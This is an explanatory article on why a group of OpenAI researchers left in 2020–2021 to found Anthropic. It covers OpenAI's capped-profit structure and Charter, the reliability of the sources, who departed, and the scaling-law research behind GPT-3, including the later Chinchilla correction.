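# The 2020–2021 Departure of OpenAI Researchers Who Founded Anthropic

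## What was OpenAI before the split, and how do we know what happened there?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In December 2020 its vice president of research, Dario Amodei, resigned along with a group of colleagues, and in 2021 they founded a competitor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic has since become a public company worth about $1 trillion, as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). The people involved attribute the departure to a dispute over how dangerous AI might become and to quarrels about money, honesty, power and credit, but they disagree considerably about how much each mattered.

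### From nonprofit to capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors including Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business committed $1 billion. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

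Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, co-chaired OpenAI with Musk and later became its chief executive. Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a prominent machine-learning researcher, directed research and became chief scientist. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training, arrived from Google in mid-2016, according to Keach Hagey's March 2026 account of the split in the Wall Street Journal, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Brockman recruited Amodei's sister Daniela, who had also worked at Stripe, and she rose to vice president of safety and policy, her title in AI Business's *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*.

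Musk, the biggest initial donor, left the board in February 2018, and Fortune (2019) reported that he reduced his commitment at about the same time. OpenAI's stated reason for his departure was a conflict of interest, because Tesla, his car company, was taking a growing interest in commercial AI. The laboratory lost its main backer just as its leaders were coming to believe that they needed far more money than planned.

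That year OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the principles it would follow in developing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but OpenAI defined it more strictly as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, and warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, a retreat from the openness of 2015.

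The passage that mattered most in the later disputes is known as the merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race, with too little time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what might trigger the promise.

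This commitment is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned or estimate its chances of success. The Charter gives the two-year test only as an example of what a typical trigger "might be". It also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy for safety and good policy alone would not be enough. An OpenAI executive could therefore cite the Charter in favour of racing ahead until somebody decided that the condition for yielding had been met.

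When OpenAI announced a new corporate structure on 11 March 2019, it said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors received reduced payouts or nothing (OpenAI, 2019). The word "merge" does not appear in the Charter. OpenAI could assist another laboratory by lending it staff or sharing research, but a large investor might be able to block a merger. This became a point of contention when Microsoft negotiated its $1 billion investment later in 2019.

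OpenAI adopted the new structure because it was short of money. Its leaders had concluded that the most impressive AI systems needed the most compute (the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the hardware that performs them) and that they would have to invest billions of dollars. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so they created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give employees something like equity, but capped what anyone could earn. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any excess would go to the nonprofit.

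The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came before their financial returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. In March 2019, the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and five people from outside the company. One of the five was Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist married to Daniela Amodei, one of those who later left.

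OpenAI LP then employed about 100 people in three areas it called capabilities, safety and policy. Its leaders said that daily work would not change and that they would focus on new technology rather than commercial products. They had dropped that focus by the time they began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. A representative told TechCrunch that OpenAI had been discussing the structure with everyone involved for more than a year.

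Little of this arrangement survives. OpenAI reaffirmed both the clause and the cap on returns in a later statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. But according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission as well as serve its shareholders. In April 2026, Euronews reported that OpenAI no longer promised to step aside for a safer competitor.

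### Two meanings of "safety"

By 2019, much of OpenAI's most promising work was on language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. OpenAI announced GPT-2 that year and GPT-3 in 2020. Its leaders all said they cared about the safety of such systems, but "safety" referred to two different worries.

Someone who says they left OpenAI "over safety" could mean either of two risks. One is misuse of existing models, for instance by people who want to produce spam or propaganda. The other is catastrophe from much more capable future systems, which might pursue goals that their makers did not intend and could no longer correct. OpenAI's 2019 announcement listed both "malicious humans subverting deployed systems" and machines that pursue goals their operators had specified badly. A laboratory can guard well against misuse and still alarm people who are concerned about future systems.

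The journalist Karen Hao thinks it was the second meaning that divided the company. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, she traces the division partly to effective altruism, a movement whose adherents try to calculate how to do the most good by multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. On that reasoning, even an unlikely event is worth great effort to prevent if it could kill everyone, and the movement's founders came to rank rogue AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Hao writes that many of OpenAI's safety researchers were early adherents, and that the future founders of Anthropic fundamentally disagreed with Altman about how seriously to take the danger. In her reading, this also changed how they saw Altman's conduct, and Dario Amodei saw a threat to humanity's future in behaviour that another employee might have put down to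 ordinary executive manoeuvring.

That interpretation is plausible, and it would explain why disputes about candour are so hard to separate from those about safety. But it does not establish that Altman behaved as Amodei believed he did.

### What the evidence consists of

Documents from the period are the most reliable evidence, although they establish only what OpenAI promised in public. They also need some care, because copies of the 2015 founding statement differ. The one OpenAI now hosts expresses the hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the press release that Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, the phrase ends "as is possible safely". Neither copy includes an explanation for the difference, which matters because safety is central to the dispute.

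Public statements from the months after the exit explain little about it. When Anthropic announced its first funding in May 2021, Dario Amodei spoke of building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and did not accuse OpenAI of anything. The founders have said more in interviews since. In a March 2022 conversation that Matuschak excerpts in *Anthropic AI*, Daniela Amodei said the aim was to get a group together for a focused research bet on AI that people could steer and interpret. Such interviews are first-hand evidence of motive, but the speakers were by then recruiting staff and raising money for the company whose origin they were describing.

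Sworn testimony came much later, when Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit's mission went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. By 19 May, Fortune was describing the trial as finished. Unlike people interviewed by magazines, witnesses testify under penalty of perjury and face cross-examination, but lawyers ask them about what matters to the case. Musk had left OpenAI's board nearly three years before the Amodeis resigned, so a trial about promises made to him is a better source on OpenAI's early years than on the departure.

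Most of the detail about what happened in private comes from journalists. The first substantial report, and the thinnest, was *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021), published in the Financial Times five months after the exit. Citing two unnamed people familiar with the split, Waters and Kruppa wrote that the schism "followed differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's investment. Two anonymous sources are not many, but the report is useful because they spoke before ChatGPT existed and before the two companies were competing for the same customers.

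Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on a much wider range of sources. According to Big Think, she interviewed more than 260 people who worked for OpenAI or were close to it. The Nation (2025) reports that over 90 of her interviewees were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, and that she used company memos and Slack messages but got little direct access to the company. She is unlikely to be speaking for Anthropic, because she describes both the people who fear AI and those who want to accelerate it as "preaching from the same bible", each claiming the moral authority to control the technology. However, she has her own thesis that AI companies are empires, and her selection of material supports it.

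Hagey's Wall Street Journal article arguably has the most balanced sourcing, since she drew on current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. She also quotes from an email Altman sent to the board in November 2019. She does not say how many sources she had, and much of the article consists of scenes with only three or four people in the room. Readers can often guess whose account of a scene they are reading by noticing whose feelings she describes.

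In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman in the New Yorker, which they discussed in a podcast interview, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). They spoke with more than a hundred people and with Altman, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Their main contribution was the documents they obtained: memos by Sutskever and over 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. Sutskever's memos bear only indirectly on 2020, because he wrote them around the time the board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. Amodei's notes bear on it directly, and hindsight cannot have coloured them because he wrote them at the time. But he chose what to write down, he was already suspicious of Altman for part of the period, and nobody who disagreed with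 him could correct the record as he made it.

Kevin Roose's article in The Atlantic, drawn from the forthcoming book *The AGI Chronicles*, followed in September 2026. According to 量子位's Chinese summary, *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat logs.

OpenAI had about 100 employees in the spring of 2019, and only a handful of them took part in the leaders' arguments. Hao, Hagey, Farrow and Marantz, and Roose must therefore have interviewed many of the same people, so these totals do not add up to several hundred independent witnesses. Where two of their accounts agree about a private conversation, the most likely explanation may be that the same participant told the story twice.

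The 2017 "Countries plan" best illustrates what we can and cannot establish from the sources. The idea was to raise money from governments by offering them a stake in future AGI or access to it. Hagey reports that Brockman proposed selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. In Roose's account, as retold by 龙 in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, five people described a plan by Brockman and Sutskever to auction rights to the technology to governments. Roose also cites a December 2017 email in which Amodei warned colleagues that the plan would worsen an arms race. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project and had never considered selling AGI to any country.

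The email is strong evidence that Amodei objected on principle in 2017, rather than inventing the objection after he became a competitor. It is much weaker evidence of what Brockman and Sutskever had in mind, because it is their opponent's description of their idea. The two sides agree that OpenAI's leaders discussed some arrangement with governments, but they still dispute whether it amounted to a sale.

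Anonymous sources pose a different problem when no published document supports their claim. In 2023 the New York Times reported that Amodei and other researchers had gone to the board to try to push Altman out, and had left when they failed. The passage, which the programmer Willison quotes in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, cites three unnamed people familiar with the attempt. Hagey describes a scene from early 2020 in which Altman accused the Amodei siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and they denied it. The denial does not refute the Times report, since the siblings could have approached the board months later, but it does mean that the claim of an attempted removal should carry the label "according to three unnamed people" wherever it appears.

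Both companies also have a commercial interest in how the split is explained. Hagey found that Anthropic's staff refer internally to a brand strategy of being the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and a founding story about leaving OpenAI on principle fits that strategy. OpenAI, which was preparing its own stock-market listing in 2026, has an equally clear interest in a story about ambition and personal dislike. Most of the detailed accounts date from 2025 and 2026. The people giving them were recalling conversations from five to nine years earlier, and many stood to gain or lose depending on which explanation was believed.

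## Who left, and what had they done at OpenAI?

OpenAI (2020) announced the departures on 29 December 2020 in a short post that named only one of the people leaving, Dario Amodei, who had been there for nearly five years. According to the post, he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which they had told the company would probably involve more research and less product development. Readers had to piece together the other names from tweets and LinkedIn profiles. Biographies published since then cover the careers of most of those who left, and Anthropic gave its own list of founders in 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public.

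### The founders' jobs at OpenAI

Journalists usually credit seven or eight people with founding Anthropic, depending on whether they count Ben Mann. All eight had worked at or with OpenAI, and six of them co-wrote its 2020 paper on GPT-3.

| Person | Position at OpenAI | Main work there |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Head of the safety team, then research director, then vice president of research | Early safety research; led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
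| Daniela Amodei | Manager, then vice president of safety and policy | Managed the team during GPT-2's development |
| Jared Kaplan | Physics professor who worked with OpenAI from 2019 | Scaling laws; GPT-3 |
| Sam McCandlish | Research lead, 2018–2020 | Scaling laws; GPT-3 |
| Tom Brown | Research scientist | Lead engineer on GPT-3 and first author of its paper |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | Studying what happens inside neural networks |
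| Jack Clark | Head of policy | Policy work; co-author of the GPT-3 paper |
| Ben Mann | Member of the technical staff | GPT-3; second-named author of its paper |

Dario Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team in his first years at the company. In 2018 he became director of research, and later vice president. By his own description, he set the overall research direction and led the effort to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. In its farewell post, OpenAI thanked him for his work on both models and described him as co-leader of research with Ilya Sutskever. Some people call him OpenAI's former head of safety, which is accurate for his early years there, but for at least two years before he resigned, his main responsibility was making OpenAI's models more capable.

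His official biographies are not entirely reliable either. World Economic Forum's *Dario Amodei* credits him as a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that people prefer when they compare several. That is fair, though he had several co-authors. But the same page also calls him "co-creator of ChatGPT", which OpenAI released almost two years after he left.

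Daniela Amodei was a manager, not a researcher. According to Wikipedia's article *Daniela Amodei*, she joined in 2018, managed the team during GPT-2's development, and then moved to safety and policy. By the time she left, she was responsible for much of what outsiders would consider OpenAI's safety work, and her brother for much of its research.

Kaplan and McCandlish came from theoretical physics. Kaplan wrote his Harvard thesis on holography, a topic in the study of gravity, and had been on the faculty at Johns Hopkins University since 2012, according to *Jared Kaplan* in LabIndex, an unofficial directory of AI researchers. He began working with OpenAI in 2019, and the GPT-3 paper lists him under both institutions. Because he still had a university post, he "left OpenAI" only in a loose sense, which may be why some early lists of the leavers omit him. McCandlish has a Stanford doctorate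 in theoretical physics and was a research lead at OpenAI, according to NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*. Both men worked on scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow.

A Wall Street Journal profile, published in German by Bilanz as *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), counts three scientists with doctorates, a former journalist and a dropout among the seven founders. Dario Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish hold the doctorates, all in physics or a related field. Clark is the former journalist.

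Brown was an engineer with a master's degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. NeuronFeed's *Tom Brown* describes him as lead engineer on GPT-3, which fits his being listed first among the paper's 31 authors. Olah, unlike the rest, worked on interpretability, the attempt to find out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. He did this research first at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, and then at OpenAI, where he led the work. He also co-founded Distill, a journal for explaining machine learning clearly, according to NeuronFeed's *Chris Olah*.

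### Seven founders or eight?

The number of founders took on legal importance in October 2026, when Anthropic applied to list its shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Dario and Daniela Amodei and "our five other co-founders" would be the only initial members of the Founder LLC, which would hold a single special share with 50.1% of the total vote on most shareholder matters. One exception is the election of a majority of the board, which a separate trust controls.

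The five others are Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah. Mann appears in a footnote on page 248, which Dina (2026) quotes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. In the footnote, Anthropic acknowledges that Mann is "often referred to as a co-founder" and has been part of the company since its founding in January 2021. It also states that he is not a member of the Founder LLC, that he will have no part in deciding how the special share votes, and that "co-founders" elsewhere in the document does not include him.

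Zara Stone of the San Francisco Standard reported the omission on the day of the filing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Stone that Mann's role had not changed and that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". That answer does not explain why Mann, who was there from the first month, does not have a founder's vote.

Anthropic has been inconsistent about this for years. Less than two weeks before the filing, it called him "cofounder Ben Mann" when it opened an office in Singapore. *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), the transcript of a July 2025 interview, also gives him that title. But Stone found that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken of seven co-founders at a Bloomberg event in 2024, and that a company video from that December, billed as a conversation with "our cofounders", featured seven people without him. It seems unlikely that Anthropic demoted him in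 2026 to simplify its share structure, since Amodei was already leaving him out in 2024.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported from the filing that the seven also hold nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each. Seven is therefore the right number when the question is who controls the company and holds founders' shares, but eight is arguably more useful for the history of the split, because Mann worked on GPT-3, left OpenAI with the group and was at Anthropic from the beginning.

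### Who else left, and when

The most complete list from the time is in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many people interested in AI risk post. Commenters added names as they learned them. Clark and Olah had announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. The pseudonymous writer Gwern reported that Brown, McCandlish, Mann and a researcher named Tom Henighan had also left. Someone then checked LinkedIn and found that Daniela Amodei had apparently left in December, the engineer Nicholas Joseph in January, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who had worked on policy, in February.

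This evidence is second-hand, and a LinkedIn date might refer to the last day of work or the last day on the payroll. But nobody seems to have disputed the names, and everyone named in the previous paragraph went on to work at Anthropic.

Accounts of the split give different totals, from "a handful" to "nearly a dozen" or "about a dozen", mostly because the writers had different dates in mind. OpenAI's "handful" referred to the people who were planning the project with Amodei at the end of December. In *Anthropic*, a profile for the Indian magazine Open, Singh (2026) describes Amodei and six colleagues celebrating their last day at OpenAI together on a video call, which is consistent with "a handful".

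By the time Anthropic announced its first funding in May 2021, the number was eleven. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, a news report from that time named the two Amodeis "along with nine other OpenAI employees", and AI Business had the same figure in its headline. The LessWrong commenters' list also comes to eleven if Kaplan, whom they did not mention, is added to the ten people on it who joined Anthropic. The match could be a coincidence, since the commenters may have missed somebody and reporters may not have counted a professor as an employee. But it suggests that "nearly a dozen" and "a handful" describe the same group a few months apart.

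"About a dozen" could also come from counting everyone who left OpenAI that winter, whether or not they joined the new company. The LessWrong discussion includes two who did not, which would bring the total to thirteen.

Sources also disagree about the year. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the technology news site The Information, lists all seven founders as leaving in 2020, while Dina dates Mann's exit to 2021 and NeuronFeed gives the same year for Brown. The difference matters little because the founders resigned around the turn of the year. Anthropic dates its founding to January 2021, so writers who treat leaving and founding as one event tend to choose the later year. The later dates for Joseph and Askell are more informative because they show that people kept leaving for weeks after OpenAI announced the exit.

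### Paul Christiano and the others who did not join

Paul Christiano was the most important person to leave without joining Anthropic. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to the EA Forum page *Paul Christiano*. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, even if the systems become more capable than the people supervising them.

One LessWrong commenter wrote that the departures of Amodei, Olah and Clark suggested OpenAI was doing more to increase the risks from AI than the commenter had thought. The commenter's biggest remaining uncertainty was what would happen with Christiano and his team. Early in 2021 Christiano announced that he had left too, and another commenter wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI.

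Christiano set up the Alignment Research Center, an independent organisation, instead of joining Anthropic, and later worked on AI safety and standards in government. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee.

His path makes it hard to treat the winter's resignations as one collective protest, since someone who believed that OpenAI was beyond repair would probably not have joined its board in 2026. But he may have thought in 2021 that he could do better research elsewhere, and in 2026 that the board needed people like him. Neither belief would be much evidence of whether the Amodeis were right, so the dates alone do not justify counting him on either side.

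Jacob Jackson was the other person on the LessWrong list who went elsewhere. His new project was a website called same.energy. Nothing connects his departure with the dispute.

Jan Leike joined OpenAI around the time Christiano left. In response to worry about OpenAI's remaining alignment research, a commenter noted that Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team. Leike, Christiano, Brown and Dario Amodei had all worked on an early RLHF paper published in 2017. By February 2021, Brown and Amodei were starting to build Anthropic, Christiano was on his own, and Leike was at OpenAI.

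### What OpenAI lost

The eleven people who left were probably no more than a tenth of OpenAI's staff, since the company had about 100 employees in the spring of 2019 and described 2020 as a year of "dramatic change and growth". But they were concentrated in certain teams, and the author lists of OpenAI's papers give a rough idea of which ones.

The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, and eight of them (about 26%) are among the eleven who went to Anthropic: Brown, Mann, Kaplan, Askell, Henighan, Clark, McCandlish and Dario Amodei. The proportion understates the loss in one way, because the eight include the first two authors listed and the last. In machine learning, the first authors usually did the most work and the last author usually led it. The paper lists four people as equal main contributors, and two of them left.

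Counting authors also overstates the loss, because an author list treats everyone alike. Clark worked on policy, not on building the model. The 23 authors who did not go to Anthropic included Sutskever and Alec Radford, who had led the work on the first GPT model. OpenAI lost much of the leadership of its most important project but kept most of the people who knew how to build a large language model.

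None of the seven members of the Reflection team, OpenAI's main alignment group at the end of 2020, went to Anthropic. All seven, including Christiano, were listed on a 2020 paper about training models to summarise text from human feedback. At least four of the other team members or their colleagues on the paper stayed at OpenAI for some time after the departures. Dario Amodei was also listed on the paper, but by then he was running research as a whole.

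Interpretability is a less clear case. OpenAI lost Olah, who led the work, but the group's 2020 Distill article "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" had six authors, and he is the only one of them among the eleven. In policy, OpenAI lost Clark, Askell, and Daniela Amodei, the vice president who oversaw the area.

Most of OpenAI's full-time alignment researchers did not follow the founders to Anthropic, so the popular description of Anthropic as OpenAI's safety team walking out is mostly wrong if "safety team" means those researchers. It is closer to the truth for the senior people who left, who included the vice president of safety and policy, the head of interpretability and a vice president of research who had once run the safety team. Many of the rest had spent their last years at OpenAI making language models larger and better. They could have been as worried about safety as the alignment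 researchers, perhaps more so because they had seen how quickly the models improved, but one can't tell that from their job titles.

OpenAI partly filled the leadership gap by promoting Mira Murati to senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Altman described making AI safer as "a key part of Mira's new role". In explaining the promotion, the company praised her leadership during the launch of its first commercial product, an API that let customers send requests to its models.

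## What did the scaling-law research show, and why did it raise the stakes?

Several of Anthropic's founders spent their last years at OpenAI testing an idea that Dario Amodei had set out in an internal memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to 龙's summary of Kevin Roose's Atlantic article, the 26-page memo dates from 2017. Roose says Amodei argued that machine intelligence is essentially a function of scale, so bigger models are smarter.

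Amodei described the memo in early 2026 in Patel's podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He recalled writing that cleverness and new techniques matter very little, and that only about seven things matter much. Four of them were the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth was an objective (the score that training tries to improve) that would keep working at any size. The last two concerned the numerical stability of very large training runs. If he was right, a laboratory needed chips, text and money more than a theory of intelligence.

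Amodei told Patel that the memo was not about language models in particular, and that people were then also trying robotics and systems that learned to play games. Roose credits the memo with steering OpenAI towards language models. It could have had that effect even if its argument was general, but the idea was not Amodei's alone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, calls Ilya Sutskever "an early advocate for scaling" models of this type in its list of contributions.

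The memo's date is also slightly uncertain. Amodei told Patel that he already held the hypothesis in 2017, but also that GPT-1, which OpenAI published in June 2018, "had just come out" when he wrote the memo. Either way, the memo was a conjecture, and the systematic measurements came later.

### Measuring the effect of scale

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for which they trained many language models of different sizes. They judged each model mainly by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen before.

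A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of about 2.3. At 50% the loss would be about 0.7, and at 100% it would be zero. The models in the study had 50,257 tokens to choose from, so giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of about 10.8.

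Kaplan and colleagues measured a model's size by its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words, because the trends were cleaner without them. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well.

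Kaplan and colleagues also changed the models' shape while holding the number of parameters roughly constant, which made surprisingly little difference. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer network with the same shape as GPT-2. That fits the memo's claim that clever design matters little, but the type of network still mattered. All these networks were transformers, the type OpenAI used for its GPT models. An older type, the LSTM, did as well near the start of a passage but fell behind later on.

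Size, data and compute each had a regular effect. As long as the other two were not holding a model back, its loss followed a power law. For a model with N parameters, the fitted formula was:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The exponent, 0.076, determines how quickly the loss falls. The large constant depends on how one divides text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. Under a power law, multiplying the model's size by a given factor changes the loss by the same proportion, whatever the starting size. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84.

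The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.93 for one with 15 billion. This means the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rises from about 10% in the smaller model to about 14% in the larger one.

For compute, the exponent is 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. The table shows the same calculation for all three fitted exponents.

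| What increases | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 95% of before | 84% of before | About 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 94% of before | 80% of before | About 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 97% of before | 89% of before | About 1 million times |

These returns are small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a later survey of the field, also reports that each doubling of parameters or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. The result was remarkable for its regularity. The compute trend held over a 100-million-fold range, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the upper end. A laboratory could train a set of cheap models, extend the trend line, and estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it.

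They also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. The best model size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore build a model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss with less text. This is why the best split favors model size, even though the table shows loss falling faster with data than with parameters.

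Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Their results implied that developers should train very large models and stop early, when the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. They estimated that this would take 65% less compute than the usual practice of training a smaller model almost to its limit.

Half of the paper's ten authors went to Anthropic, whereas only about a quarter of the GPT-3 authors left. The five were Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the research, Amodei, who had given guidance throughout, and Tom Brown and Tom Henighan. Benjamin Chess, Rewon Child, Scott Gray, Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu did not go with them. Two more of Anthropic's founders, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, were among those thanked for discussions and comments on drafts.

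### Using the formulas to build GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was the first very expensive test of the idea. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of the same general design, and Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens. They estimated the compute with a simple rule:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens is about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Brown and colleagues used a slightly more exact parameter count and got 3.14 × 10²³.

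Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a computer that performs a million billion operations per second, so one such machine would have needed about ten years. GPT-2 had taken tens of petaflop/s-days. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster of chips provided by Microsoft.

Brown and colleagues justified GPT-3's size with the earlier scaling results. Loss had fallen smoothly as models grew, and lower loss tended to go with better performance on practical tasks. They thought it plausible that larger models would also be better at learning a new task from a few examples in the user's request, without further training. To test this, they trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

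"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, followed the scaling-law research of Jared Kaplan and colleagues in training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was then usual. Its list of contributions credits Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with having "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains", and says that Dario Amodei "designed and led the research".

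Brown and colleagues extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude and found at most a slight departure from the predicted power law. This is better evidence than the original fit, because predicting new results is much harder than fitting a curve to existing ones. GPT-3 also did better than the smaller models on most practical tasks, especially when it was given examples.

Kaplan and colleagues warned that their formulas must eventually fail, because human language is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce its loss to zero. Two of their equations contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, although they thought both figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. In January 2020 they called that point "many orders of magnitude away", but by May OpenAI had trained a model with more than a third of that compute.

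### The Chinchilla correction

One part of the recipe turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between model size and training data. The first of their three estimation methods showed the optimal model size and amount of data each growing in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.50, and the other two gave similar results. As the compute budget grows, the model and its training data should therefore grow in about equal proportion, instead of most of the increase going to the model.

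Hoffmann and colleagues traced the difference partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had set the size of their training steps. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, which engineers usually shrink on a schedule as a run goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, so when they measured the loss partway through a run, the steps were still too large and the loss was higher than a short run with its own schedule would have achieved. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. Most of their models were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the true relationship curves slightly at larger sizes.

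To test their answer, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On a large set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3.

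By this standard, GPT-3 was far too big for its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model of its size needed between 3.7 and 4.2 trillion tokens, at least twelve times as many as it was trained on. Their figures imply roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had fewer than two. At that ratio, GPT-3's compute budget would have trained a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

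The correction came more than a year after the founders had left OpenAI, so it cannot have influenced their decision. It also did not undermine their main belief, since the loss still fell predictably with compute and a developer could now get more from the same budget. But Kaplan and colleagues had fitted an exponent of 0.73, which later work put at about 0.5, even though their curves had seemed to fit the data very well. They had admitted that they had no solid theoretical explanation for any of the laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws.

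### What loss does not predict

Researchers could forecast a model's loss without knowing what the model would be able to do. Arithmetic was the clearest example in the GPT-3 study. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, could add or subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time, and it got less than 10% of the answers right on every other kind of arithmetic problem. GPT-3 got two-digit additions right every time and three-digit additions 80% of the time. By the formula for parameters, the difference in size between the two models should lower the loss by only about 18%, and nobody could have predicted the jump in arithmetic from that figure.

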